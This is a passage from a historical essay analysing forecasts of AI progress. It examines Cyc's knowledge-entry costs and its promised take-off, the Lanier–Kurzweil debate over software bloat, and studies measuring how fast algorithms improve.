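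Their estimate of the project's size had also grown. Liu infers from the 1985 figures that the finished system would have held about 50,000 concepts. By 1991 Lenat expected a million. The computer scientist Alan Kay made one of the calculations behind the new figure by multiplying 30,000 articles by 30 concepts each.

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed before learning could take over varied. Around 1990 the team estimated that a million assertions covered 0.1 per cent of common sense and that learning would take over at 10 to 50 per cent. That implies a threshold of 100 million to 500 million assertions, which the team would have had to reach in five years. The break-even figure of 1991 was 10 million. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the plan had always been to prime the pump with about a million hand-written axioms, a number he had just reached, and that Cyc was now "moving toward the transition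 point".

A threshold that can be anywhere between one million and 500 million is too imprecise to use for planning. Such a wide range also makes the theory hard to refute, because its author can explain away every failure to take off by raising the number.

In 2001, Lenat forecast that Cyc would hold as much knowledge as a typical person by 2007 and everything humanity collectively knew by 2011. He released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc and expected volunteers to enter facts over the internet. Cyc did not pass 10 million entries until the following decade, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

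### Eighty minutes per rule

Liu gives totals for the whole project of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which averages $100,000 per person-year and nearly $7 per assertion. The cost is uncertain, because Liu reports $60 million by 2002, while Cycorp, in an undated account on its website, puts research and development spending in the first decade alone at $100 million.

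The totals seem inconsistent with another of Lenat's figures. He reported that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw the knowledge out of someone, debug the entry and test it. At that rate, 30 million rules would take 40 million hours, or 20,000 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. That is ten times the 2,000 person-years the project used.

Most of the gap probably comes from treating rules and assertions as the same thing. An assertion is any statement in the knowledge base. A rule, in the strict sense, is a general assertion that lets a program draw conclusions about many cases, like the one about reacting only to events one is aware of. Somebody can type an assertion like "Masons are builders" in seconds. The sources don't use the terms consistently. Liu's summary mentions 30 million rules in one place and 30 million assertions in another, and in 1995 Lenat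 himself called statements such as "Surgeons are doctors" rules.

A rough calculation shows that the figures could be consistent if most entries were made quickly. In the 2000s Cycorp built a database of terrorist groups for the American government. Lightly trained analysts could add up to 100 assertions an hour to it, or one every 0.6 minutes, by correcting forms that the program had partly filled in. If every entry in Cyc had taken either 80 minutes or 0.6 minutes, 2,000 person-years would have been enough for about 2.8 million slow entries and 27.2 million fast ones. The true number of slow entries must be lower, because the staff also spent years on reasoning software and on work for customers.

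The gap already existed in 1995, so faster entry in later years cannot fully explain it. Lenat reported that year that a million handcrafted axioms had taken 100 person-years, or 12 minutes each. At 80 minutes each, they would have taken 667 person-years. Many of them must have been short, or translated from earlier entries into the new language.

The number of entries is a poor measure of knowledge, as Lenat pointed out, because a better design can reduce it. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. One assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand specifying what kind of work each one is, made roughly a million statements such as "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary.

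The cost per assertion is better evidence of whether Cyc had begun to learn by itself. If it had, the cost should have fallen towards zero. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and 70 cents after 2015. A sevenfold fall over such a long period looks more like people getting better with practice. Liu suggests that later entries were also easier because they recorded business rules that customers had already written down.

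In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of labour, and probably twice that. His higher figure for the labour was almost exactly right, but he was wrong about what that labour would achieve.

### What Cyc could do

Cyc found paying users. Lamont Wood's 2005 profile *The Cost of Common Sense* described a company of 54 employees besides Lenat that sold services mainly to pay for its research. Lenat told Wood that perhaps half the funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go.

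In 2016 Lenat announced that the work was essentially finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quoted him on "the doneness of Cyc" and described Lucid, a new company that would sell it. One customer was the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors looking for study participants could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The system was supposed to return the right patients and explain why it had selected each one.

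Lenat later said that the clinic's system had needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer queries had already been in Cyc. These figures are the best evidence that general knowledge entered for no particular purpose could be useful in a specialised job, though they come from the seller. They do not show that a system built only for heart surgery would have done worse. Liu quotes former employees who suspected that some of Cycorp's customers would have been better off with specialised systems, and who remembered programmers writing algorithms by hand to make demonstrations work. Liu treats these stories as unverified.

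Progress in reading mattered most to Lenat's plan. In 2006 Cycorp researchers reported that Cyc had translated English sentences into its own language with the help of statistical tools, and that human reviewers judged about half of the translations correct. In the two applications that Cycorp described in detail, the clinic's system and the terrorism database, users had to choose among Cyc's interpretations of what they had typed.

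### The critics and the defence

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Its makers never published results on a public benchmark, researchers outside Cycorp made little use of it, and its known commercial uses resembled those of ordinary expert systems and databases. The essay is openly hostile in places, and Liu had to piece the story together from scattered sources because Cycorp kept most of its work private. That secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about the quality of Cyc's reasoning. It is a much weaker explanation for why no one saw a take-off, since a machine that had read the world's books and begun its own experiments would have been hard to hide and very profitable to sell.

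People with more sympathy for the method reached similar conclusions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both supporters of explicit knowledge in AI, complained in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished. In 2016, Davis wrote that most of the field regarded it as an elaborate failure. The software designer Stephen Wolfram, who admired Lenat, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023), but admitted that he had never managed to use it.

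Lenat last defended Cyc in a 2023 paper with Marcus, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argued that language models produce fluent answers that nobody can fully rely on, whereas Cyc can show every step from its premises to its conclusion. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking the language model's output. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose research group has built its own systems on part of Cyc's knowledge, credited the project with showing that symbolic methods could scale up to a significant part of common sense.

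This is a reasonable argument for using knowledge that people have checked, but it differs from the one Lenat made in 1985. He presented hand entry then as the only way to build machines that learn, whereas by 2023 he was presenting it as a way to improve the reliability of machines that had learned by another method.

### Common sense, hand entry and take-off

Lenat's original argument combined three independent claims: that programs need common sense to be flexible, that people must enter it by hand, and that machines will learn quickly once they have enough of it.

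The claim that software needs common sense has held up best. McCarthy's cholera example is hard to dismiss, and Cyc's trouble with ordinary English also supports the claim. It is weaker for narrow jobs. Digital's configuration program and much of the software that competed with Cycorp's were useful without any general knowledge.

The claim that people must enter this knowledge by hand rested on the 1985 judgment that learning methods could not scale up without it. That judgment was fair for the methods of the day, but it was also a prediction about methods nobody had invented, and the prediction failed when language models learned a great deal of common sense from text. Lenat and Marcus came close to conceding this in their 2023 paper. They wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding English, and they hoped such models could translate text into Cyc's language.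 Under the original plan, hand-entered knowledge would enable Cyc to read, but Cyc now needed help from models that had learned to read without it.

The take-off claim has less support than either of the other claims. The take-off did not come at one million, 10 million or 30 million assertions. The threshold could be higher, but by Liu's estimate the number of assertions doubled about every six years, and at that pace another tenfold increase would take about 20 years.

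## Software bloat, Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil's reply, 1995 to 2001

The bloat premise came from everyday experience with operating systems and word processors, which often seemed no faster on a new computer than earlier versions had been on an old one. It had little to do with AI until Jaron Lanier used it in 2000 to argue that faster chips would not bring intelligent machines. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech-recognition systems, replied in 2001.

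### Wirth's law

In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was slowing down faster than hardware was speeding up. This became known as Wirth's law, though Wirth credited the observation to Martin Reiser. Wirth thought people tolerated ever larger programs because hardware was improving so quickly, and because customers could not tell essential features from ones that were nice to have.

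A milder version of Wirth's law circulated as a joke about the heads of Intel and Microsoft: "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away." If every 18 months brings chips that are twice as fast and a word processor that needs twice as many instructions to open a letter, the letter opens no faster. Under Wirth's law, the number of instructions grows faster than chip speed. If it triples with each new version, opening the letter takes 1.5 times as long after 18 months and about five times as long after six years. After 30 years, a letter that once opened in a second would take nearly an hour. Customers would go back to an old version long before then, so Wirth's law can describe a few bad years but hardly a permanent trend.

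Wirth believed that programmers could avoid the problem. Between 1986 and 1989 he had helped develop Oberon, a system meant to show that software could be convenient while using a fraction of the usual memory and processing power. Most of the industry instead let its software grow. Bert Hubert's *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) criticizes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs and simple products that import 1,600 pieces of other people's code. Hubert picked extreme cases, but they suggest that software bloat persisted after Wirth died in January 2024.

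If bloat is mainly a habit, it is not much of an obstacle to AI, because a team that needs all its computing power has good reason to write lean code. But Lanier suspected that the problem might lie in the nature of software itself.

### Lanier's reverse Moore's law

Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published "One Half a Manifesto" on the website Edge in September 2000. In it he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", one of which was that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. He did not dispute that hardware would keep getting faster. By his figures, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every year and a half, so a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But people could not write software much better as their computers got much faster, which Lanier called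 the "Great Shame of computer science".

Lanier admitted that his "reverse Moore's Law", by which bloat uses up every gain in hardware, was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases. Speech recognition was an awkward exception to his law because it had improved through statistical methods that learn from recordings and could make good use of faster machines.

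Lanier's main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Indexing took an hour in about 1990, but ten years later it ran overnight on a far faster laptop. He gave two technical reasons. Most important algorithms need more than twice as much work when the amount of data doubles, and some parts of a computer improve faster than others, so the slow parts hold up the rest. In his case, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data to and from the disks.

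To help separate these reasons, suppose that a laptop's speed and the amount of data on it both double every 18 months. After nine years, both have doubled six times and are 64 times their starting values. The table shows what happens to a job that originally took an hour with a million items of data.

| Work needed for n items grows with | Increase in work | New running time |
|---|---|---|
| n | 64 times | 1 hour |
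| n log n | 83 times | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| n² | 4,096 times | 64 hours |

With a bad algorithm, the faster computer falls far behind. But indexing is mostly sorting, and good sorting methods belong in the middle row. They would have added 18 minutes to Lanier's job, not a whole night. The mismatch between disk capacity and reading speed explains more of the delay. If the disk holds 64 times as much and the computer reads it only eight times as fast, reading all of it takes eight hours instead of one.

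The new laptop in this example could still read the files from the old one in under eight minutes. The job took all night because there was more to index. Lanier gave no evidence that the indexing program had got worse, so his story is a better example of growing demands than of bloat.

A company's files may grow without limit, but the human brain stays the same size, so Moravec's estimate of its computing power was a fixed number that faster machines would eventually reach. Steeply rising computing requirements could make that number very large, but they would not make it grow as computers improved. Kurzweil added that the brain thinks in real time using connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits, so there must be some way to produce intelligence with a practical amount of computation. Lanier's point about algorithms applies more strongly to programs that search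 through combinations. If a program must try every combination of yes-or-no choices, a computer 64 times as fast can handle only six more choices in the same time.

### Brittleness, legacy code and layers that change slowly

Lanier put much of the blame on brittleness, writing that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". McCarthy had used the word for programs that fail on cases nobody foresaw. Lanier also applied it to programs that break when somebody changes them or the software around them, since one wrong character can stop the whole program.

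As a program grows, more of it consists of legacy code, old code that is hard to change because other parts rely on it. Programmers spend more of their time on small incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes. Programmers on deadlines make this worse by taking shortcuts, because planning ahead for the next programmer is slow and costly. Lanier thought Moore's law tightened the deadlines, because companies hurried out new versions to make some use of each faster processor. He added that some of these problems might arise even if "non-human agents" wrote the code. That is plausible, because a company can also press a machine to finish a feature quickly.

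Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle. He pointed to programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, and said he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. These examples are good evidence that large programs can be reliable. But Lanier had said that making complex software "reliable but modifiable" was essentially impossible, and that people could only approximate this at great expense. Landing software is reliable partly because its makers test it at great cost and change it reluctantly.

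George Dyson, a historian of technology, made a different argument in a reply on Edge, which McCarty (2000) reproduced in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Dyson claimed that bad code on good hardware gives the same results as good code on bad hardware, and that bad code was pushing computing towards fault-tolerant methods like those of living cells.

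Von Neumann's method depends on redundancy, which works much better against faulty hardware than against faulty code. If three computers each give a wrong answer one time in 100, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all three run the same program with the same mistake, they give the same wrong answer and the vote doesn't correct it. Dyson may have been right that sloppy software could lead to more tolerant designs, but he did not describe how.

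The comparison with biology was also open to dispute. In *The Gory Antigora*, an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Lanier wrote that small changes to DNA usually have small effects or none, which lets evolution build on them, while small changes to software often cause crashes from which nobody learns anything. The programmer Eric Raymond objected in *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. But Lanier had said "usually", and one exception does not show how common such mutations are.

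Lanier also considered whether one program might improve quickly and repair the rest, even if most software stayed bad. His example was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Running on the Linux operating system, it might grow huge thanks to Moore's law and one day have an insight and rewrite Linux. Lanier objected that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs quickly become resistant to drugs, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a new applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it will look much like other applets. Lanier was no more hopeful about evolving software by random variation and selection, which had produced some impressive isolated results in over a decade but had not made software better in general.

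Lanier said only that this "might be" an inherent trade-off, and human culture is a large counterexample. Human genes have changed little in the past few thousand years, while what people learn and teach one another has changed enormously. Kurzweil made a similar point about Lanier's remark that evolution never invented the wheel, noting that it produced a species that did. A fast layer can therefore change a great deal while the slow layer beneath it barely changes. A neural network doesn't have to rewrite Linux to become useful, and large ones later learned to translate languages and write programs on computers running Linux. The AI agents that rewrote large programs in 2026 are a more direct test of Lanier's claim.

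### A planet of helpdesks

Lanier then asked what the world would look like if hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre. After another 20 or 30 years of Moore's law, he wrote, maintaining computers would occupy almost every living person: "We're talking about a planet of helpdesks." He partly welcomed this because it would bring full employment by capitalist means. He also thought bad software would protect humanity by making the more frightening uses of biotechnology and nanotechnology slow and expensive.

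The forecast, which was partly a joke, was for some time between 2020 and 2030. Taken literally, it was clearly wrong by 2026, since most people's work was not computer maintenance. Lanier later argued that users do much of the maintenance without pay when they install updates and recover from glitches, so nobody records it. That is true, but this work is still very far from occupying almost everyone. He had overlooked that a fix, like the packaged software Brooks recommended, costs almost nothing to copy, so a few programmers can repair a very large number of computers.

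Lanier was more careful about AI. He claimed that Moore's law would not outpace the problems of software, but made an exception for "unforeseen intellectual achievements". He said that computers would not become "superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if software developed over the next half century as it had over the last. He also left open whether software was unwieldy by nature or because people made mistakes in writing it. If the forecasts of superhuman machines had any credibility, he said, this was the most important question about humanity's future.

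Others reported the argument without these conditions. The journalist Damien Cave, in *Artificial Stupidity*, summed it up in his own words as a claim that code could not keep up with processing power and never would. In the same article, Lanier recalled that in his twenties he had believed he could cure software of its brittleness and had spent a lot of time trying: "I ultimately didn't pull it off." This was first-hand evidence that the problem was hard, though one person's failure shows little about what a whole field could do in 30 years.

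The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed a tension in the essay and asked, in a reply that McCarty also quoted, whether Lanier thought believers in AI were pursuing something impossible or something they might achieve but should not. Lanier's hedge was consistent with either reading. But the rest of the essay, which called the whole enterprise of AI an "intellectual mistake", gave readers little reason to expect the missing achievements.

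In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, written in November 2000 after he and Kurzweil had spoken at the same event, Lanier denied that fundamental achievements were arriving faster and faster. He thought they came in bursts, as in physics around 1900 and in biology in his own time. If so, the next burst could come in computer science, and nobody could be confident that it would take long. In 2006 he called the nature of software a "wild card" and accepted that a rapid take-off would become possible if someone eliminated brittleness. He warned that work on the problem produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless.

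The hedge was partly right, since AI did need new ideas as well as faster chips. But Lanier himself had mentioned and dismissed neural networks, the approach that later worked, so it was not entirely unforeseen.

### Kurzweil on prices and programmers

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he took from a colleague. He meant that people absorbed in the difficulties of today's work underrate how fast their field is moving. In 1985, he wrote, biochemists who had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could read it all in 15 years. But if they read twice as much each year as the year before, the total passes 100 per cent in the fourteenth year.

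The genome example is a good warning against straight-line forecasts, but sequencing a genome means repeating the same kind of measurement billions of times, with a known endpoint. In 2001 nobody could say what fraction of the software for human-level AI already existed, or whether it was doubling. Lanier's postscript made this objection in general terms. He wrote that computers were getting bigger and faster, but that this did not mean computer science was improving exponentially too.

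Lanier also suspected Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. In 1966 *Time* magazine had extrapolated real trends and concluded that by 2000 nobody in America would need to work. Kurzweil answered that adding more data made his curves clearer, and that when one technology reached its limits, as vacuum tubes had, another took over. His answer concerned the price and speed of hardware, which Lanier had not disputed.

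Kurzweil invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a 15-year-old computer. He thought programs still responded slowly because users kept demanding new functions, and that the delays would soon disappear if they stopped. Both men thought that new software uses up the gains from faster hardware. They disagreed about whether users got enough in return, and neither offered measurements.

Kurzweil did offer prices for speech-recognition software:

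| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it to a user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

This is strong evidence that software had improved, but weaker evidence of why. By Kurzweil's estimate, hardware doubled every year, or improved about 65,000-fold over the 16 years, so much of the software's improvement may have come from running statistical methods on faster machines. The $50 price also suggests that the makers could spread their costs over many customers.

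The starting price is uncertain too. Time's *Can We Talk?*, a report from the mid-1980s, gave an expected price of about $24,000 for Kurzweil's own VoiceWriter. That was probably a more ambitious product than the $5,000 package, which Kurzweil did not name. A higher starting price would strengthen his case by making the fall in price steeper.

Kurzweil relied on his memory of 40 years of writing software to estimate how programmers' own productivity had grown. He said that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. If that means 14 person-months against 144, productivity had risen about tenfold, or doubled every seven or eight years. His figures for the earlier period were minimums, so the rate could have been faster, and he estimated a doubling every six years.

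Kurzweil's estimate that productivity doubles every six years is modest for an optimist, since it implies a gain of only about 3.2 times in a decade. Brooks had predicted in 1986 that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years, and Kurzweil's estimate for all developments together is well below tenfold. The two men largely agreed about how slowly programmers' productivity grows, but Kurzweil did not think it would hold AI back for long.

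### Sixteen times against 17 million

Over 24 years, a quantity that doubles every six years doubles four times and grows 16-fold. One that doubles every year doubles 24 times and grows about 17-million-fold. On Kurzweil's own figures, then, hardware would pull ahead of programmers by a factor of about a million between 2001 and 2025. What this means for AI depends on how the two combine:

| How programming and computing combine | Total gain after 24 years |
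|---|---|
| They multiply | About 270 million times |
| Each takes half the time at the start, and one must follow the other | Just under 32 times |
| The slower one sets the limit | 16 times |

Hardware and software gains multiply when better programming makes each computer operation more useful. If a chess program can choose equally good moves after examining a sixteenth as many positions, and its computer becomes 17 million times as fast, the program chooses its moves about 270 million times as fast. In the middle row, the computing soon takes almost no time, but the project can never be more than 32 times as fast because the programming still takes a thirty-second of the original total. Brooks's limit on what better tools can do follows from the same arithmetic. The bottom row fits a payroll program for a new tax law. A firm cannot use the program until somebody has written the rules,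 no matter how fast the firm's computers are.

The hardware gain hardly matters in the lower two rows. With Lanier's doubling time of 18 months, hardware would improve about 65,000-fold instead of 17-million-fold, and the totals would still be just under 32 and 16. In the top row, the doubling time matters a great deal, and a doubling every year was optimistic. Computing per unit of energy, a related measure, doubled only about every 2.6 years after 2000.

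Computing could also replace programming, as it did in Moravec's text-reading programs. The slow growth of programmers' output would then matter less over time. Lanier's argument holds only if the lower rows of the table describe AI. Kurzweil's optimism depended on those rows being wrong about programs that learn, though they could still be right about payroll programs.

Even so, Kurzweil thought human-level AI would have to wait for software. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to match a human brain by 2020, but thought the software would take until around 2030. He and Lanier disagreed about whether the delay would last ten years or much longer.

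### The genome, learning and the brain

Kurzweil expected a short delay because the brain has a fairly short design. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimated that it contains 23 million bytes of useful information, which was less than Microsoft Word. He also estimated that describing the connections in an adult brain would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome therefore cannot list the connections and must instead specify a process that starts with partly random wiring and organises itself in response to experience.

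This is a strong argument against the claim that people would have to write an impossibly long program. At 30 bytes a line, 23 million bytes is about 770,000 lines, a small fraction of the 50 million that McCarthy reported for AT&T's telephone-switching software. The argument also counts against the premise that knowledge must be coded by hand, since a genome that size is too small to hold what an adult knows about the world. Kurzweil said explicitly that nobody would program intelligence link by link, as in Cyc.

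A short program can still be very hard to find, though, and evolution took billions of years to arrive at this one. So the argument limits how much people would have to write, but not how long they would need to work out what to write. The genome also does nothing without a living cell to read it, so a complete description of how to build a brain would have to include some of the cell's machinery.

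Kurzweil thought part of the answer was the self-organising methods that programmers already relied on in his own field, pattern recognition. These included neural networks and Markov models, which represent a sequence such as speech by the probability of each step following the last. Such programs can behave in complex ways that their designers neither programmed nor predicted, so Kurzweil thought they could become more complex without becoming more brittle. He did not call them an easy short cut, and he agreed with Lanier that simply setting up a huge evolutionary program and waiting would fail, because it would get stuck on solutions that no small change could improve.

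This part of the reply has held up best, because the AI systems that eventually became good at language were neural networks whose abilities came mostly from training.

Kurzweil placed most weight on a plan to reverse-engineer the brain by working out how each of its several hundred regions processes information and then writing software that does the same. He thought 30 years was a conservative estimate for modelling all of them in detail. As evidence, he cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts used these models to prepare sound for a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier ones could not do. Kurzweil also wrote that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year.

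Watts showed that copying part of the brain could be useful, but the auditory system is among the parts whose job is easiest to state and test. A programmer can play two voices to a model and check whether it separates them. No comparable test existed for the regions involved in planning a holiday or following an argument. Better scans would show how those regions are wired, but not necessarily what the wiring does.

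Reverse engineering the brain did not deliver human-level AI. Developers of the leading systems of the 2020s used artificial neurons that only loosely resemble real ones, and did not build the systems from models of brain regions. Kurzweil had hedged by saying that reverse engineering was not the only route, but he had also called it a "specific game plan" and based his timetable on it. In December 2026 his date of around 2030 could still prove right and looked far more reasonable than it had in 2001, but this was because of progress from training on text and code that people had written. Brain scans had contributed very little to that progress.

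## Forecasts that treated software as the slow part, 2005 to 2013

After his exchange with Lanier, Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast that machines would far exceed human intelligence by 2045, an event he called the singularity. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he explained that he had written the book to answer his critics, including those who said that "software is stuck in the mud" while hardware advances quickly. The book did not persuade them. In the following years, prominent sceptics restated the objection, and researchers made the first serious attempts to measure how fast software was improving.

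### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves thought the singularity would be "a very long time coming". In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), they argued that running existing programs faster would not be enough, because people would also have to write much smarter ones. According to a summary by AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their argument covers three possible ways to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch.

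Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow the first route, understanding the brain, because the more scientists learn about it, the more complicated the next thing to understand becomes. Big discoveries, such as how connections between neurons strengthen with use, had come irregularly and not at an accelerating rate. They expected the same trouble with copying a brain, because a scan shows where the parts are but a working copy also requires knowing how each part behaves. They also expected the brake to slow attempts to build AI from scratch, where research seemed to be far from the goal and not speeding up.

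AI Impacts objected that the argument contained no measurements. Someone who knows only that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go can't tell whether the goal is 30 years away or 300.

Kurzweil had already given most of his answer to Allen and Greaves's complexity brake when he told Lanier that the brain's design must be short because the genome is short. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the brain. If so, nobody needs to catalogue all the variation that neuroscientists keep finding. He now expected people to work out the principles of every brain region within about twenty years. They had not done so by 2026, so Allen and Greaves were closer to right about neuroscience.

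They were wrong about why that mattered. They wrote that on anything like Kurzweil's timetable "we absolutely require" a massive acceleration in understanding every facet of the brain, but AI then advanced quickly without one. Their weakest step was the third route, where they assumed that people must understand how minds work before they can build one. The technologist Lincoln Cannon attacked that assumption within days. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) points out that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, which did not produce capable AI either, but his point also holds for neural networks, which engineers can train without being able to explain how the trained network works.

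### Kaku and progress in bursts

In *Physics of the Future* (2011), the physicist Michio Kaku listed six roadblocks to the singularity, two of which concerned software. He wrote that a computer might match the brain's speed but lack the programs to use it, and that "although hardware may progress exponentially, software may not". He thought engineering often improves exponentially, but that basic research, from Newton to Einstein and since, has advanced in bursts with long pauses.

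Lanier had described research similarly, and Kaku's version has the same weakness, which is that the next burst could come soon. Progress in bursts also isn't necessarily slow. A field that makes no progress for nine years and then improves a thousandfold in the tenth has averaged about a doubling every year.

Cannon (2012) replied in *Speculating Around Speculative Roadblocks to the Singularity* that software was already improving faster than exponentially, and that "even the government reports algorithms are beating Moore's Law". He gave no evidence for the first claim. The second probably refers to a December 2010 report by the US president's science advisers.

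### A 43-million-fold gain

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), contains the figure that became the most quoted in this dispute. It came from Martin Grötschel, a German optimisation expert, and concerned linear programming. This is a method for choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best result within fixed limits. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times as fast.

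Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, and the two factors multiply. The job would have taken a month with the new processors and old algorithms, or about 17 hours with the new algorithms and old processors. Over those 15 years, hardware speed doubled about every 18 months, and the efficiency of the algorithms doubled slightly more than once a year.

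This is a clear counterexample to the claim that software cannot improve as fast as hardware. But it is a single problem, and Katja Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), thought Grötschel had very likely chosen it to show a large gain. Grace also reported figures from Robert Bixby, another optimisation researcher, for a type of linear programming. In the years before 2004, algorithms contributed a factor of 3,300 and hardware a factor of 1,600, so the gain from algorithms was about twice the gain from hardware, compared with 43 times in Grötschel's example. Algorithms then improved little until 2011.

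More importantly, the advisers wrote in the same passage that algorithms for speech recognition, translation and chess had improved remarkably in the past decade, but that the gains were hard to quantify because they were as much in quality as in speed. The figure came from linear programming, a field outside AI where the improvement could be measured, because nobody had an equivalent figure for AI.

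### Grace's six domains

Grace wanted to know how quickly algorithms improve in general, partly to judge how fast AI might improve once it was doing the research. The study covers six areas. Grace compared running times directly where programs had run on the same hardware in different years. Elsewhere, Grace took the total improvement and subtracted the estimated contribution of faster computers.

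| Area | Progress | Share due to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions) | Solving times fell 5 to 15% a year in competitions | Nearly all |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | Roughly half |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | Roughly half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear |
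| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half |
| Mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Speed doubled every year | Apparently all |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Grace lists Go and chess under game playing, and mixed integer programming under operations research. Overall, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. Measured in doublings, this means that when hardware becomes about 1,000 times as fast, better algorithms add a further factor of roughly 32 to 1,000.

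The average covers a very wide range of rates. A program that takes 10 per cent less time each year is about three times as fast after a decade, while one that doubles in speed every year is about 1,000 times as fast. Separating the effects of software and hardware was also difficult. In 2008 the maintainers of a Swedish rating list for chess programs moved to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, just as a much stronger version of the program Rybka came out. The top rating jumped, and Grace had to compare other lists to estimate that the new computer accounted for about 120 points of the rise.

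These results count against the bloat premise in the areas Grace studied, since software there added to hardware gains instead of using them up. They are also some evidence against Kaku, because progress in chess, Go and factoring was fairly steady over periods of a few years (though nearly all the progress in chess after 2006 came in one jump). They provide much less evidence about the programming-effort premise, because Grace had hardly any data on how many people worked on each problem. Rising output could have come from more programmers rather than more productive ones.

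### Why the benchmarks may not represent AI

People tend to notice and report the problems on which progress was fast. Grace's data on satisfiability show how much this matters. For 189 practical or handcrafted problems that appeared in two successive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 19 per cent a year. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had chosen other problems in hindsight to illustrate how much solvers had improved. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996.

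Progress was also faster on harder problems. Among the 189, problems that had first taken less than a second to solve improved by 9 per cent a year, and those that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24 per cent. A researcher can therefore get a high or low rate of progress by choosing harder or easier problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, cited the presidential advisers' claim as an example of the bold claims people had made about algorithms. They reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to get a broader picture, because they thought such claims often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems (Thompson and Sherry, 2022).

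Even a broader sample of algorithms would leave out what people most wanted to know about AI. In linear programming, everyone agrees what a correct answer is, and a slow method for finding it has existed since the 1940s, so progress means finding the same answer sooner. In 2003, no program could read a novel and explain why a character had lied, however long it ran, so there was no method to speed up. The software bottleneck argument is mainly about abilities like this one, which programs lacked entirely.

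Grace's sixth area, machine learning, comes closest to them, and the evidence there in 2013 favoured the pessimists. Ernest Davis, the critic of Cyc, told Grace's colleague Chris Hallquist that language programs typically made quick early gains and then very slow progress. In 1979 a graduate student's program extracted about 40 per cent of the facts from certain newspaper stories. About 35 years later, after at least 20 years of intensive study, the best systems extracted about 65 per cent, although Davis warned that the two figures were not comparable. He had also written that the best software for most vision and language tasks levelled off well below human ability.

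Part of the slowdown came from how progress was measured. If a translation program's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 10 and then to 5, its accuracy rises by ten points and then by only five, but its errors halve both times. Grace pointed out that whenever progress slows by one measure, it accelerates by some other.

Davis's pattern fairly described the previous 30 years but almost immediately became a poor guide. AI Impacts later added a note to Grace's results that machine learning had progressed faster since 2013. Researchers also began to measure directly how neural networks improved, so there was less need to argue from linear programming.

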